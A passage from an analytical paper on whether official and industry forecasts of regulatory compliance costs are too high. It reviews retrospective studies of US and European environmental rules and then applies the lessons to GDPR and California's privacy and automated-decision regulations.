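Kwerel's model also assumes that firms know their costs, but a developer that has never run a required test doesn't know what it will cost. The model assumes that officials know how much damage each unit of pollution does, while officials writing AI rules are often unsure of both the harm and the cost. It also assumes that officials can choose any level on a continuous scale, but governments often have to choose between a rule and no rule. A firm then gains only if its exaggeration changes the decision, so it has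 more reason to exaggerate a lot than a little.

Officials don't take every figure at face value. If they expect exaggeration and cut all industry figures by a third, a firm whose true cost is 10 has to report 15 for officials to arrive at the right number. This puts honest firms at a disadvantage and encourages them to exaggerate too. But firms deal with the same officials for years and may need them to believe later figures. A company that tells a ministry that a rule would ruin it may also have to explain that claim to its shareholders.

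In Kwerel's model, firms also know in advance how officials will use their answers. Dasgupta and colleagues considered withholding this information. They thought firms might then tell the truth for lack of a better strategy, but would more likely exaggerate anyway.

### One-sided correction

Official cost estimates can be too high even if every firm tells the truth. Harrington and colleagues point out that when officials badly underestimate the cost of a rule, firms complain, and officials then raise the estimate or change the rule. Nobody puts the same pressure on officials who badly overestimate the cost, because a firm has no reason to object when it expects a test to cost less than the official estimate.

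For example, suppose officials estimate the cost of ten rules, each of which will really cost €100 million. They are careless but not biased, so they put five of the rules at €60 million and five at €140 million, which averages €100 million. Firms affected by the low estimates send in accurate invoices, and officials correct those estimates to €100 million. Firms affected by the high estimates keep quiet. The average estimate is now €120 million, although no firm has said anything false.

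Harrington and colleagues report that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, overestimated the cost of its 1987 formaldehyde rule because it overlooked an important substitute. They think someone would probably have caught the mistake if it had made the rule look too cheap.

Supporters of a rule would be best placed to object to an overestimate of its cost, but in US rulemaking environmental groups have rarely commented on cost figures. Correction by firms may also be weaker in the EU, where they usually see the figures only after the Commission has adopted its proposal. Their corrections are then more likely to affect bargaining in the Parliament and the Council than the assessment itself.

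### Reasons to make a rule look cheap

Some firms want a rule because it will hurt their competitors more than it hurts them. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. For example, if every developer of hiring software must pay €100,000 a year for an outside audit, a large developer with 1,000 customers pays €100 per customer, and a small one with 50 customers pays €2,000. If the small developer has to raise its prices or leave the market, the large one may gain more than €100,000 in new business. The large developer can then truthfully tell officials that the audit costs it very little. Officials who apply that figure to the whole market will underestimate the burden on small firms.

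Harrington and colleagues offer the chemical company du Pont as a possible case of a firm with reason to understate a rule's cost. Du Pont responded favourably to the regulation of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and it owned patents on several promising substitutes, so it may have seen the phase-out as a way to gain market share. But early forecasts of the phase-out's cost were too high, even with a major producer in favour.

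Officials who have spent years on a rule want it to pass, and Fraas and colleagues note that this could lead them to choose optimistic assumptions about its cost. Similarly, Robert Moses, who ran New York's big construction projects for decades, is said to have deliberately underestimated their costs to get approval and raised the figures once building was under way. His contractors had no reason to object, because they wanted the projects too, but firms that face a new rule usually don't want it and will point out a cost estimate that is too low. Harrington and colleagues checked estimates from US environmental and workplace agencies against outcomes, and on that basis reject the idea that these agencies systematically understate costs.

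Officials can also prefer a high figure. In the United States, an estimate that proves too low can embarrass the agency or help a company that sues it. Several US laws require the agency to show that firms can meet a standard with existing technology, so it bases its estimate on that technology even though firms are free to find something cheaper. The EPA office that wrote limits on factories' water pollution routinely aimed for an upper-bound estimate. Another explanation, which Simpson (2011) lists in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, is that when a rule will pass a cost-benefit test comfortably, officials have little to gain from a lower, more controversial estimate that might stir up opposition from the affected firms.

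The legal reasons apply less to the Commission, which faces no comparable lawsuits over technical comments. Its officials' motives depend more on what they are trying to get adopted. They want the cost of a new duty to look low, which partly offsets the firms' reasons for wanting it to look high. But when they propose to weaken an existing duty, the estimated compliance cost becomes the estimated saving, so officials and firms both benefit from a high estimate.

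## Forecast and realised costs of environmental and workplace rules

Comparing cost forecasts with what firms later spent is a better test of whether the forecasts run high than considering motives alone, because firms and officials sometimes want a high figure and sometimes a low one. Economists have made these comparisons mainly for American rules on pollution and workplace dangers. Later reviewers still rely on the cases that Harrington and colleagues collected in 1999.

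### Twenty-five rules

They searched the literature and asked more than 50 experts for rules that had both a forecast by a regulatory agency and a fairly detailed later estimate, usually by an academic or another outsider. Several experts thought such evidence existed for a particular rule, but nobody could find it. They found 25 such rules: ten from the EPA, eight from OSHA, four from California and three from other countries.

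Harrington and colleagues excluded industry's own forecasts because firms may exaggerate for strategic reasons. Their results therefore measure how accurate the official estimates were after officials had heard from firms. Those estimates may still include industry's exaggerations, but these comparisons can't reveal them.

They called a forecast accurate if the realised cost fell within the forecast's error range or, if the forecast gave a single figure, within 25% of that figure. They separately judged the total cost, the cost per unit of pollution or exposure removed, and the amount removed.

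| | Forecast too high | Accurate | Forecast too low | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The paper's abstract says officials underestimated the total cost of six rules, but six is the figure for unit costs, and the rule-by-rule list shows only two rules whose total cost was underestimated. The version Harrington and colleagues published in a journal in 2000 covered 28 rules. Officials had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated it for three. The other 11 estimates were about right or impossible to classify.

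The two rules in the 1999 sample whose costs were underestimated were comparatively small. The EPA expected a ban on the pesticide aldicarb to cost $135 million. It correctly predicted which substitutes farmers would use, but these controlled potato pests less well than expected, and a plant virus spread that alone may have caused more than $100 million in losses. OSHA expected a more flexible rule on platforms for high-rise building work to save firms $1.7 million a year. A construction slump cut the saving to $600,000 at best, and the rule may have cost firms money.

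Going by the paper's list, the EPA and OSHA together overestimated unit costs for six rules, underestimated them for six and got them about right for six. State and foreign agencies overestimated them for six rules out of seven.

Much of that difference comes from the kind of rule. Eight of the 25 rules used economic incentives, meaning the government charged a fee or issued a limited number of tradable permits and left firms free to look for the cheapest response. Agencies overestimated the unit cost of seven of these eight. For the other 17 rules, they overestimated it in five cases, got it about right in six and underestimated it in six. The overall tendency to overestimate unit costs in this sample therefore comes entirely from the incentive rules. A duty to test or document an AI system is more like the other 17, although a law that lets developers choose their own testing method gives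 them some of the freedom firms had under the incentive rules.

The closest match to a testing duty is a 1988 programme in Ontario that required nine industries to monitor their waste water. Officials forecast a cost of C$43.6 million, which they thought was accurate to within 20%. The realised cost was C$50.9 million, about 17% more. But officials had overestimated the cost to metal mines by about 248%, while electric power companies paid almost twice the forecast. The total fell within the expected range only because these errors offset each other, so the forecasts would have been a poor guide to which industries could afford the rule.

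### Cheaper rules that also did less

Some rules cost less than forecast because firms did less than the agency expected. OSHA's consultant predicted that three steel companies would spend about $91 million to meet a 1976 standard on coke-oven fumes, but they spent between $5 million and $7 million. A major reason was that they didn't fully comply. OSHA expected employers to spend $150 million on equipment to reduce workers' exposure to lead, but by 1994 they had spent $20 million. They had relied on hygiene and protective gear instead of cleaner plants, which protected workers but left more lead in the air than the standard allowed.

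Harrington and colleagues report that compliance differed substantially from what the agency had assumed in four of the 12 cases where total cost was overestimated. These were the rules on coke ovens and lead, a rule on cleaner petrol, from which some states withdrew, and a ban on the weedkiller dinoseb. The EPA expected the ban to cost peanut farmers $70 million in its first year. It then granted them an emergency exemption to use paraquat, which also harms the environment but was more cost-effective, so the ban saved them about $400,000 a year.

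Excluding these four rules and the eight that used economic incentives leaves only four overestimates of total cost, two underestimates and three accurate forecasts. The four overestimates are all for OSHA rules, forecast between 1972 and 1987. These are far too few to prove anything about agencies in general, and the count of 12 overestimates to two underestimates looks much less impressive.

An error in the number of firms affected misleads a government differently from an error in the cost per firm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials expect 100 factories to spend €1 million each and prevent €150 million of harm. If only 50 factories turn out to need the work, the cost falls to €50 million and the benefit to €75 million. The forecast was double the real cost, but the benefit is still one and a half times the cost, so adopting the rule was right. If officials instead forecast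 €2 million per factory when the true cost is €1 million, they will compare €200 million of costs with €150 million of benefits and drop a worthwhile rule.

An error in the baseline can also make a rule look like better value than it is. In a hypothetical case from the 1999 paper, 100 plants each spend $200,000 to bring their emissions down to 25 units a day. If officials assume that each plant had been emitting 100 units, they expect the $20 million to cut emissions by 7,500 units, at about $2,700 per unit. If each had been emitting only 50, the cut is 2,500 units, at $8,000 per unit. The forecast of total cost was exactly right, but each unit cut cost three times what officials had promised. The same could happen if most developers of hiring software already tested it thoroughly but still had to pay an outside auditor's full fee.

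### Why forecasts miss

New technology is the usual explanation for overestimates, and it clearly applies to some of the largest gaps between forecast and realised costs. Before the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power plants in 1990, analysts assumed that scrubbers, which clean the exhaust gas, would remove 80 to 85% of it and work about 85% of the time. Both figures turned out to be around 95%. Engineers also found that some older boilers could burn a mixture with 40% low-sulphur coal, while analysts had expected a maximum of 5%. In 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making HFC-134a, but from 1991 manufacturers put it in most new American car air conditioners in place of a CFC. For OSHA's 1974 standard on vinyl chloride, which causes cancer, the most credible cost forecast was $1 billion. The industry commercialised a better process for removing the chemical within a year,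 and total spending was between $228 million and $278 million.

But expected technical progress doesn't always happen. Two of the methods that OSHA expected lead smelters to adopt had still made no progress by 1995, and the only American smelter using one of them had gone bankrupt. Harrington and colleagues also note, without explaining why, that if technical progress regularly makes rules cheaper than forecast, it should do the same for public works, which are known for going over budget.

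Delay makes the effect of innovation harder to judge. Firms that predict ruinous costs may persuade a government to postpone a rule, then use the extra time to find a cheaper method. When the rule finally applies and costs little, people accuse them of exaggerating, although the original forecast may have been about right for a rule that took effect immediately. But extra time doesn't always bring costs below the forecast. The EPA's programme for inspecting vehicle emissions started long after its 1992 deadline and still cost more than the agency had forecast.

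Officials often get the baseline wrong. OSHA's consultant estimated the cost of a 1972 asbestos standard at twice its true level by assuming that workers were exposed to much more asbestos than they were. For cotton dust, OSHA overestimated the number of plants and workers affected. Textile companies also modernised their factories to compete with foreign producers, which made the dust cheaper to control. OSHA had forecast $280 million a year, and the industry spent $83 million. Baseline errors can also hide costs. In three of five rules on hazardous waste, the EPA left items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps out of its estimates because it wasn't sure the rules covered them. The rules did cover them, and when the agency later exempted these items, it estimated the saving at $200 million.

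One study of 12 EPA rules found that officials had made cost-saving changes to every rule while drafting it. Agencies sometimes make such changes days before publishing the final rule, often without asking their economists, so the published forecast may describe a stricter rule than the one firms had to follow. Harrington and colleagues think this happens often, but their evidence is anecdotal. The gap between the forecast rule and the final one is probably wider in the EU, where legislators can rewrite the proposal.

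Agencies sometimes estimate the most a rule could cost without intending to. For example, an agency that uses an old survey of pollution equipment will include machines that firms have already bought in its estimate of the rule's cost.

### Forecasts by industry

In the best-known case, some industry estimates made before the 1990 law put the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide emissions as high as $1,500 a ton. Permits to emit a ton sold for about $75 in 1997 and about $150 in early 1999, so those estimates seem to have been ten times too high.

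Harrington and colleagues call that comparison overstated. They cite the economist Dallas Burtraw, who thinks people should instead compare a forecast permit price of about $250 with a realised price of about $125. The forecast of total cost was more accurate. In 1990 the consultancy ICF forecast a cost of $450 million to $860 million a year for the first phase of the programme, and two later studies' estimates for 1995, $726 million and $832 million, fell within that range. Total spending stayed up because power companies had spent heavily on scrubbers and cut their emissions by more than they needed to. The most famous overestimate in the field was therefore too high by a factor of ten, by a factor of two or not at all, depending on which figures people compare.

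California's rule on low-emission cars is a clearer case. In 1994 the car industry estimated that the technology would add $788 to the cost of a car, while the state's air board estimated $114. In 1998 the board surveyed the realised cost and found $83. However, the board was checking its own forecast, and other researchers got a very different figure, mainly because they treated indirect costs differently.

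In 1980, the consultancy Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared industry's and the EPA's forecasts of capital spending on pollution control with reported spending under five rules from the 1970s. The study was done for the EPA. According to Simpson, industry's forecasts were too high for four of the five rules and the EPA's for three. The EPA's figures ranged from 26% below the reported spending to 156% above it, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. The data covered whole industries rather than individual rules, so nobody can be sure how much of the spending each rule caused.

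Other comparisons make industry look worse. In 1997 Hart Hodges studied cost forecasts, mainly industry's, for 12 environmental and workplace rules, and found that all the forecasts were too high, 11 of them by a factor of more than two. Harrington and colleagues object that Hodges and a co-author didn't deal with important baseline problems and sometimes compared a forecast with a later forecast instead of with real spending. But Harrington's team also compared forecasts with later forecasts for the second phase of the sulphur dioxide programme, which hadn't yet begun. A 2002 comparison of forecast and actual price changes for 17 American rules on vehicles and fuels found that the EPA's forecasts were too high in most cases, and that industry's were further off.

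There is less evidence from Europe. Simpson summarises a 2002 study by the Stockholm Environment Institute, which found that the costs industry presented in negotiations over rules were consistently higher than what firms eventually paid. He also describes a 2006 report for the European Commission on five EU environmental laws, including those on large combustion plants and nitrates. The forecast cost was at least double the realised cost for four of the laws and about right for the fifth. The report didn't cover vehicle emissions, and it was too early to check the chemical industry's estimates for REACH, which the EU only adopted at the end of 2006. In Britain, researchers using the same 25% band found that officials had overestimated the cost of five rules out of eight and underestimated two.

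Dutch forecasts were more accurate. Officials overestimated the cost of five of eight measures in a 1988 environmental plan, but only one by as much as a factor of two. Their total estimate of slightly over €12 billion was 13% above the realised cost. The 2006 report attributes this accuracy to good Dutch statistics.

Industry forecasts seem to be less accurate than official ones, which suggests that officials don't simply copy them. But people are more likely to remember and check absurdly high forecasts, so the typical industry forecast is probably more accurate than these examples suggest.

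### Newer reviews

More recent American reviews give weaker support to the idea that forecasts generally overestimate costs. Fraas and colleagues reviewed studies published between 2000 and 2018, which cover 13 EPA rules issued between 1979 and 2010. In their detailed results, firms complied in unexpected ways with ten of these rules, slightly more than the "nearly 70%" in their abstract.

The EPA expected most car factories to meet a 2004 rule on paint fumes by installing expensive treatment equipment. Manufacturers mostly changed the paint instead, and a company could often arrange this with its supplier for all its factories at once. The EPA also expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives within ten years to meet a 1998 standard, but they rebuilt only 6%, possibly because they preferred to run the old engines for longer.

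Fraas and colleagues could determine for only three rules how the change of method affected costs, and they could compare forecast and realised total costs for only three. Of the three rules with total costs, the EPA had probably overestimated two and was about right on the third, the sulphur dioxide programme. It had probably overestimated unit costs for four rules and underestimated them for two, at least for the firms studied, and two more were unclear. Fraas and colleagues concluded that they couldn't say whether costs generally come out above or below the EPA's forecasts.

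They were more confident about the causes. The EPA had misjudged the baseline for eight rules and given too little thought to innovation for six. For four rules, it had relied on engineering models that estimate the cost of equipment on the assumption that firms will buy it. One set of paper mills, for example, partly avoided the cost of treating bleaching waste by making less bleached paper. In *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, the journal version of the same work, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2023) again name the baseline and innovation as the most common problems.

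The largest underestimate involves renewable fuel. In 2010 the EPA issued a rule that required growing amounts of biofuel. It expected petrol to cost almost twice as much as ethanol by 2022, so that using more ethanol would save money, and it expected producers to make large quantities of ethanol from grasses and farm waste. Instead, the prices of the two fuels stayed close together, and producers made little of the new kind of ethanol. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reports that the price of the credits fuel companies used to comply exceeded the EPA's cost estimates by as much as 1,400% in 2013 and 2014. Speculation probably explains some of the excess, but the average and median prices were also well above the forecast.

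Morgenstern's paper covers nine case studies with 34 comparisons of forecasts and outcomes, and he found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. The Food and Drug Administration made egg farmers take precautions against salmonella, for example, but a researcher who compared salmonella cases linked to eggs with other kinds couldn't detect any effect. If forecasts overestimate both costs and benefits, officials who corrected only the costs would make rules look better than they are.

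### Can most forecasts be too high without bias?

A long series of overestimates doesn't prove that forecasts are biased. Simpson, then at the EPA, points out that most unbiased forecasts will be too high if a few rules turn out to be extremely expensive.

Suppose that officials face ten similar rules. Each has an 80% chance of costing €50 million and a 20% chance of going badly wrong and costing €300 million. The average cost is

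0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 300 = €100 million

so an unbiased official forecasts €100 million for each rule. If eight rules then cost €50 million and two cost €300 million, a researcher will count eight overestimates, two underestimates and no accurate forecasts. But the forecasts add up to €1 billion, and so do the real costs. The forecast is twice the outcome for eight rules and a third of it for two, so the average ratio of forecast to outcome is 1.67, even though nobody made a systematic error.

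Simpson gives several reasons to expect costs to be lopsided in this way. The total is an uncertain cost per unit times an uncertain number of units, so it is very high only when both are high. Because that is rare, most outcomes fall below the average. In his simplest example, each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum, and the total is below its average about 60% of the time. Innovation could have a similar effect if firms usually find a cheap way to comply but occasionally have to use a very expensive one.

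This can explain only part of the pattern in the 1999 study. If officials forecast the average in Simpson's simplest example and a researcher applies the 25% band, about 50% of forecasts are too high, 32% too low and 17% accurate, so about six in ten misses are overestimates. Harrington and colleagues found that 12 of 14 misses were overestimates, which would happen by chance only about one time in 20 at those odds. For unbiased forecasts to produce their result, the real costs would have to be more lopsided, as in the example with the €300 million rules.

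In that case, the most expensive rules should be the ones whose costs officials underestimated. Harrington and colleagues found the opposite, with more overestimates among the larger rules. This isn't decisive, since a rule can look large because somebody overestimated its cost. The renewable fuel rule, which came later, is also the kind of expensive surprise that would support Simpson's argument.

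Simpson also tested statistically whether the forecasts were biased. If forecasts are unbiased, a line fitted to realised costs plotted against forecasts should start at zero and have a slope of 1. He found only 18 rules with usable figures for both, of which eight were Dutch, six American, three British and one Canadian. The 18 included seven of the 28 rules in the 2000 journal article. The slope was 0.948 and the line started close to zero, so he couldn't reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

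That is weak evidence that there was no bias. The standard error of the slope was 0.084, so the data are consistent with any slope between roughly 0.8 and 1.1, and a slope of 0.8 would mean that rules cost about a fifth less than forecast. Nearly half of the sample comes from the Netherlands, where the forecasts were unusually good. Simpson warns in the 2014 journal version that failing to reject a hypothesis with so little data isn't a strong reason to accept it. He is more worried about inaccuracy than bias. The forecasts in his sample ranged from about a fifth of the realised cost to 11 times as much, and errors that cancel out across 18 rules are little help to a government that makes one decision at a time.

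### Which rules researchers check

Researchers mostly study rules with good data, so the rules they study are not a random sample. American power plants, for example, have to report detailed figures to the government, and 11 of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed are about the sulphur dioxide programme. Tradable permits also have a public price, which is much easier to collect than data on the spending of hundreds of firms. Harrington and colleagues add that economists like market-based rules and are interested in how they perform, as a parent is in a child's school results.

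A small change in scope can also affect the count. One reviewer told Harrington and colleagues that an American rule requiring an extra brake light on cars had cost about twice the forecast, but they left it out because they were studying only environmental and workplace rules. The results were more even in a larger sample of American rules that the White House budget office published in 2005. Of 40 rules with comparable figures, agencies had overestimated the costs of 16, underestimated 12 and been about right on 12. Nine of the sample's cases came from Harrington and colleagues, so it wasn't independent of their study.

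To avoid picking cases, Morgenstern and his colleagues tried to study entire classes of rules, such as all the EPA's standards for toxic air pollution. They couldn't get the data, so they held competitions for research proposals instead. The competitions attracted good researchers but did little to make the sample of rules representative.

Nobody can check the cost forecast for a rule that a government rejected, as Simpson notes. These studies therefore miss the most harmful overestimates, the ones that led officials to drop a rule. Officials are more likely to adopt a rule when they underestimate its cost, so a sample of adopted rules should contain too many underestimates. Researchers have mostly found overestimates anyway, which somewhat strengthens the case that forecasts are biased upward.

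The realised cost is also an estimate. Researchers can observe what firms spent but have to estimate what those firms would have spent without the rule. Most comparisons also leave out indirect costs, such as lost investment and managers' time. Some economic models suggest that the long-run cost of regulation to society is 30 to 50% higher than the direct spending. Estimates of the hidden costs to firms vary widely. One study of the steel industry found that each extra dollar of reported environmental spending could raise a firm's total costs by up to $12, while a study of 11 industries put the figure at 80 cents. If the high estimates are right, many forecasts that look too high covered only part of the real cost.

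Many of the researchers also have ties to the agencies they assess. Two of the three people who wrote the 2021 review work at the EPA, as Simpson did. The EPA partly funded the 1999 study, and Morgenstern, who co-wrote it, was on leave from a senior post there. These researchers have published many results that are awkward for the agency, but more research by people without such ties would help.

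Germany does this checking routinely. According to a paper from the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, ministries have had to evaluate their major rules since a government decision in 2013. A rule qualifies if officials expect it to cost businesses or public authorities more than €1 million a year, with similar thresholds for the cost to citizens. The Federal Statistical Office measures the actual compliance cost two years after the rule takes effect. The plan for the parliamentary term that began in 2017 was to evaluate more than 100 rules, several times as many as in most of the academic samples.

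Every rule above the threshold qualifies, so nobody can favour famous failures or rules with convenient data, but the threshold depends on the forecast. If officials predict that a rule will cost businesses €5 million a year and it costs €500,000, the statistical office will measure it and record an overestimate. A rule forecast to cost €500,000 that actually costs €5 million falls below the threshold, so the office may never measure it. The programme could therefore find that forecasts run high even if officials err equally often in both directions. Measuring a random sample of the rules below the threshold would correct for this.

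## Cost forecasts for earlier data and AI rules

Forecasts of the cost of environmental rules exceeded the real cost most when firms could switch to a cheaper machine or chemical. Data and AI rules leave less room for this because they mostly require people's time, for example to write notices, keep records, or answer customers who want copies of their data.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a factory budgets €1 million for a filter and then finds one for €400,000. It permanently saves €600,000, and other factories can buy the same filter. A software company that budgets 400 hours a year for documentation, at €50 an hour, expects to spend €20,000 a year. In the second year it may need only 250 hours because it can reuse its templates, and practice or better software can also reduce the hours. But it still has to pay for updates every year as the product changes, and wages rise.

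A data rule can also stop a firm from doing something profitable, such as combining two customer databases. The firm loses income without spending anything, so this loss doesn't appear in a forecast of compliance costs.

### How the EU forecast a saving

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It replaced a 1995 directive that each member state had turned into its own national law. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012) forecast that the new law would reduce the burden on business by about €2.3 billion a year.

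That figure covers only one type of compliance cost, administrative burden, which is the cost of giving required information to authorities or the public. Officials also set the business-as-usual share at zero for every item, which assumes that no firm would tell its customers anything about their data without a law.

Almost all of the saving came from replacing 27 national laws with one. Officials assumed that, to adapt to the law of another member state where it was established, a firm needed ten hours of legal advice at €250 an hour, €2,000 of translation and ten hours of clerical work at €50 an hour. This comes to €5,000 per country every five years, or €1,000 a year. They estimated that 926,272 firms were established in at least one other member state, 573,407 of them in four or more. Counting two countries for each firm in "two or three" and four for each firm in "at least four" gives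 2.9 million cases, or €2.9 billion a year.

The table rebuilds the forecast from the hours, rates and numbers of firms that officials used, in millions of euros a year.

| | One-off cost counted every year | One-off cost spread over five years |
|---|---|---|
| One law instead of 27 | +2,911 | +2,911 |
| No routine notices to authorities about data processing | +130 | +130 |
| Clearer information for the public | −882 | −176 |
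| Showing compliance | −582 | −582 |
| Reporting data breaches | −20 | −20 |
| Net saving | about 1,560 | about 2,260 |

The Commission published the higher total as its headline figure and the lower one at the end of its technical annex. The difference seems to come from two hours of clerical work per firm to rewrite privacy notices. Officials described this as a one-off cost, but they counted it every year in the annex. Spreading it over several years is more sensible, so the headline figure is better.

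Other assumptions caused larger errors. Translation makes up 40% of the assumed cost of each extra national law, but a firm with Polish customers needs a privacy notice in Polish even when every country has the same law. Removing translation from the estimate cuts the projected saving from a single law by almost €1.2 billion.

The number of firms is even less plausible. Officials took the share of firms that sell across borders from surveys, including one of companies with more than ten employees, and applied it to firms of every size. About 92% of EU firms are smaller than those in that survey. The EU had only about 250,000 medium-sized and large firms, less than half the number that officials assumed were established in four or more other countries. If the survey result held for all 1.6 million firms with ten or more employees, and no smaller firm was established abroad, the saving from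 a single law would be about €530 million, and the headline saving would become a net cost of about €120 million. This is too pessimistic, since some very small firms do operate abroad, but it shows that whether officials forecast a saving or a cost depended on a guess about those firms.

### What the forecast left out

The Commission estimated some other costs but did not subtract them from its forecast saving of €2.3 billion. The proposal required large companies to appoint a data protection officer to check that they followed the law. At €80,000 a year each, officers for all 40,000 large companies would have cost €3.2 billion, more than the forecast saving. Officials assumed that nine in ten companies already had somebody doing the job, though they acknowledged that nobody could determine the number with certainty. This assumption reduced the estimate to €320 million.

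Firms would also have to assess the risks of certain uses of data before starting them. The Commission estimated the cost of three example assessments at €14,000, €34,500 and €149,000, but it had no total because it never estimated how many assessments firms would carry out. Ten thousand assessments a year at the middle figure would cost €345 million.

Officials expected only 1,000 extra data breach notices a year across the EU, at €20,000 each. Their own panel of 383 small and medium-sized firms suggests far more. Twenty-seven of those firms had had personal data lost, stolen or misused. The same share of the 8.8 million firms in the calculation would be about 620,000 firms, or 62,000 notices a year if each had one incident per decade. But the estimate of €20,000 per notice was probably too high, since 11 of the 12 panel firms that gave a cost for informing people had paid €2,000 or less.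 At €1,000 each, 62,000 notices would cost €62 million, about three times the €20 million forecast. These numbers are rough because the panel consisted of volunteers.

Firms and other stakeholders had supplied or confirmed several of the prices, including the lawyer's hourly rate, the officer's salary and the cost of a notice. Officials supplied most of the quantities, such as the hours per task. The forecast was therefore industry-informed but too favourable to the rule. Even exaggerated prices have little effect when officials multiply them by very small quantities or leave the result out of the total.

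### Rival forecasts and measured effects

The British government disputed the forecast. In July 2012, the Ministry of Justice objected that the Commission hadn't costed many of the measures and might have overstated the benefits of a single law, according to The Register's *Gah! EU data protection will STIFLE business, moans gov.UK* (2012). In November the ministry published its own assessment, which estimated a net cost of £100 million to £360 million a year for the UK alone, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Government Challenges Expected Benefits of Draft European Data Protection Regulation*.

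The two governments disagreed mostly about costs that the Commission had barely counted. Hunton Privacy Blog's *UK Concerned About Economic Impact of European Data Protection Reform Proposals* (2012) reports that the ministry put breach reporting at about £90 million a year and risk assessments at about £80 million. The British figure for breach reporting was several times the Commission's figure for the whole EU. Information Age's *New EU data rules will cost UK £220m a year, says MoJ* reports that the ministry also expected people to request their data more often once firms could no longer charge £10 for it, and that the Commission had excluded the cost of these extra requests.

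The ministry opposed the proposal and had reason to look for costs. By contrast, the European consumer organisation BEUC (2014) argued that businesses would gain significantly from harmonised law and less paperwork.

The measured effects on firms are closer to the British view, though smaller than many critics feared. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the main studies. Demirer and colleagues found that firms stored 26% less data. Because data is a small part of firms' spending, their total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6%. Frey and Presidente found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%. The burden fell mainly on small firms, while large ones gained market share.

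For a firm with annual costs of €1 million, an increase of 0.1 to 0.6% is €1,000 to €6,000 a year. In 2012 the Commission estimated that the average firm would pay €100 once to provide clearer information and €200 every three years to show compliance. The 0.1 to 0.6% increase reflects data becoming more expensive to use, while the Commission's figures cover paperwork. Legislators also changed the proposal before they adopted it in 2016. Nobody can therefore calculate an exact forecast error, but firms' costs rose, although the headline forecast was a saving.

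Engineering is another cost missing from the 2012 calculation. *Analyzing the Impact of GDPR on Storage Systems* (2019) finds that 31 of the law's 99 articles bear directly on data storage. Some of the duties require the system to write data each time it reads data, which slows it. Better storage software could reduce this cost, so it is more like the price of a filter than the cost of staff.

Studies of lost sales can overstate what a rule costs the economy. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites a study by Goldberg and colleagues that found a 12% fall in page views and online sales in data from Adobe. Some of that fall may be visits that the software no longer recorded because users hadn't agreed to tracking. Customers who leave one shop may also buy from another, so one firm's lost revenue can exceed the economy's lost output. Adding the fall in profits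 to the rise in production costs would also count some of the same money twice.

The 26% drop in storage is a loss for firms, but it is also partly what the law was meant to achieve, since data that a company never stores can't leak. Nobody has a comparable figure for what people gained from the drop, so the measured results cover only the losses to firms.

The baseline is uncertain too. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes the law as an extension and refinement of the 1995 directive. But in the Commission's panel, only 27% of firms said they always gave people the information that existing law required, and 21% said they never did. When such firms hired lawyers before 2018, part of the bill was for duties they had ignored for years. Officials wouldn't normally count that part as a cost of the new law, though the firms would have seen it as one.

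### California's privacy law

After California passed its own privacy law in 2018, the state's attorney general had to write detailed regulations under it. Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues prepared the forecast for the attorney general's office. Their *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2019) put the initial cost of complying with the law at $55 billion, or 1.8% of the state's economic output, according to ANA's *California Estimates $55 Billion Initial Cost for State Businesses to Comply* (2019). ANA, an advertisers' association, called the findings highly troubling.

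Most of that cost came from the law itself, which the attorney general couldn't change. The California Department of Justice's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates the additional cost of the regulations at $3.09 billion. Both figures can be correct because the larger one compares the law with no law, while the smaller one compares the regulations with the law alone. Quoting $55 billion as the cost of the regulations would overstate it by a factor of about 18.

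The forecast also put the number of businesses covered between 15,643 and 570,066, a 36-fold difference. Officials listed the same $12 billion benefit for the regulations and for two alternatives, which cost $4.67 billion and $2.34 billion. If every option brings the same benefit, the cheapest one always looks best, so the comparison was little help in deciding how strict the regulations should be.

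The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* argue that the cost estimate was too low and that benefits would be much smaller. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement of what firms later spent, so the case can't settle the dispute.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California's newer rules are closer to AI regulation. They require some businesses to audit their cybersecurity every year, assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, and tell people when software makes hiring or other significant decisions about them. People can often opt out or ask how the software reached its decision.

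In August 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) forecast that its proposed rules would affect 52,326 businesses and cost them $3.5 billion in the first year and about $1 billion a year afterwards. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) did the underlying analysis in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a rival report commissioned by the state's Chamber of Commerce, Genest and Williams (2024) predicted a substantial net loss for businesses, consumers and governments.

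After the public comments, the agency's board told staff in April 2025 to narrow the rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The forecast ten-year cost then fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) gives the final cost of each part but not the earlier cost. The earlier costs below are estimates worked backwards from the agency's stated reductions. The estimate for automated decisions assumes that the 83% saving reported in Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) applies to all ten years. The estimate for audits is what remains of the old total after subtracting the other parts.

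| Ten-year cost, $ billion | Earlier draft (estimated) | Final rule | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | 6.0 | 3.44 | 2.6 |
| Automated decisions | 2.6 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| Risk assessments | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Other changes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Total | 9.73 | 4.83 | 4.9 |

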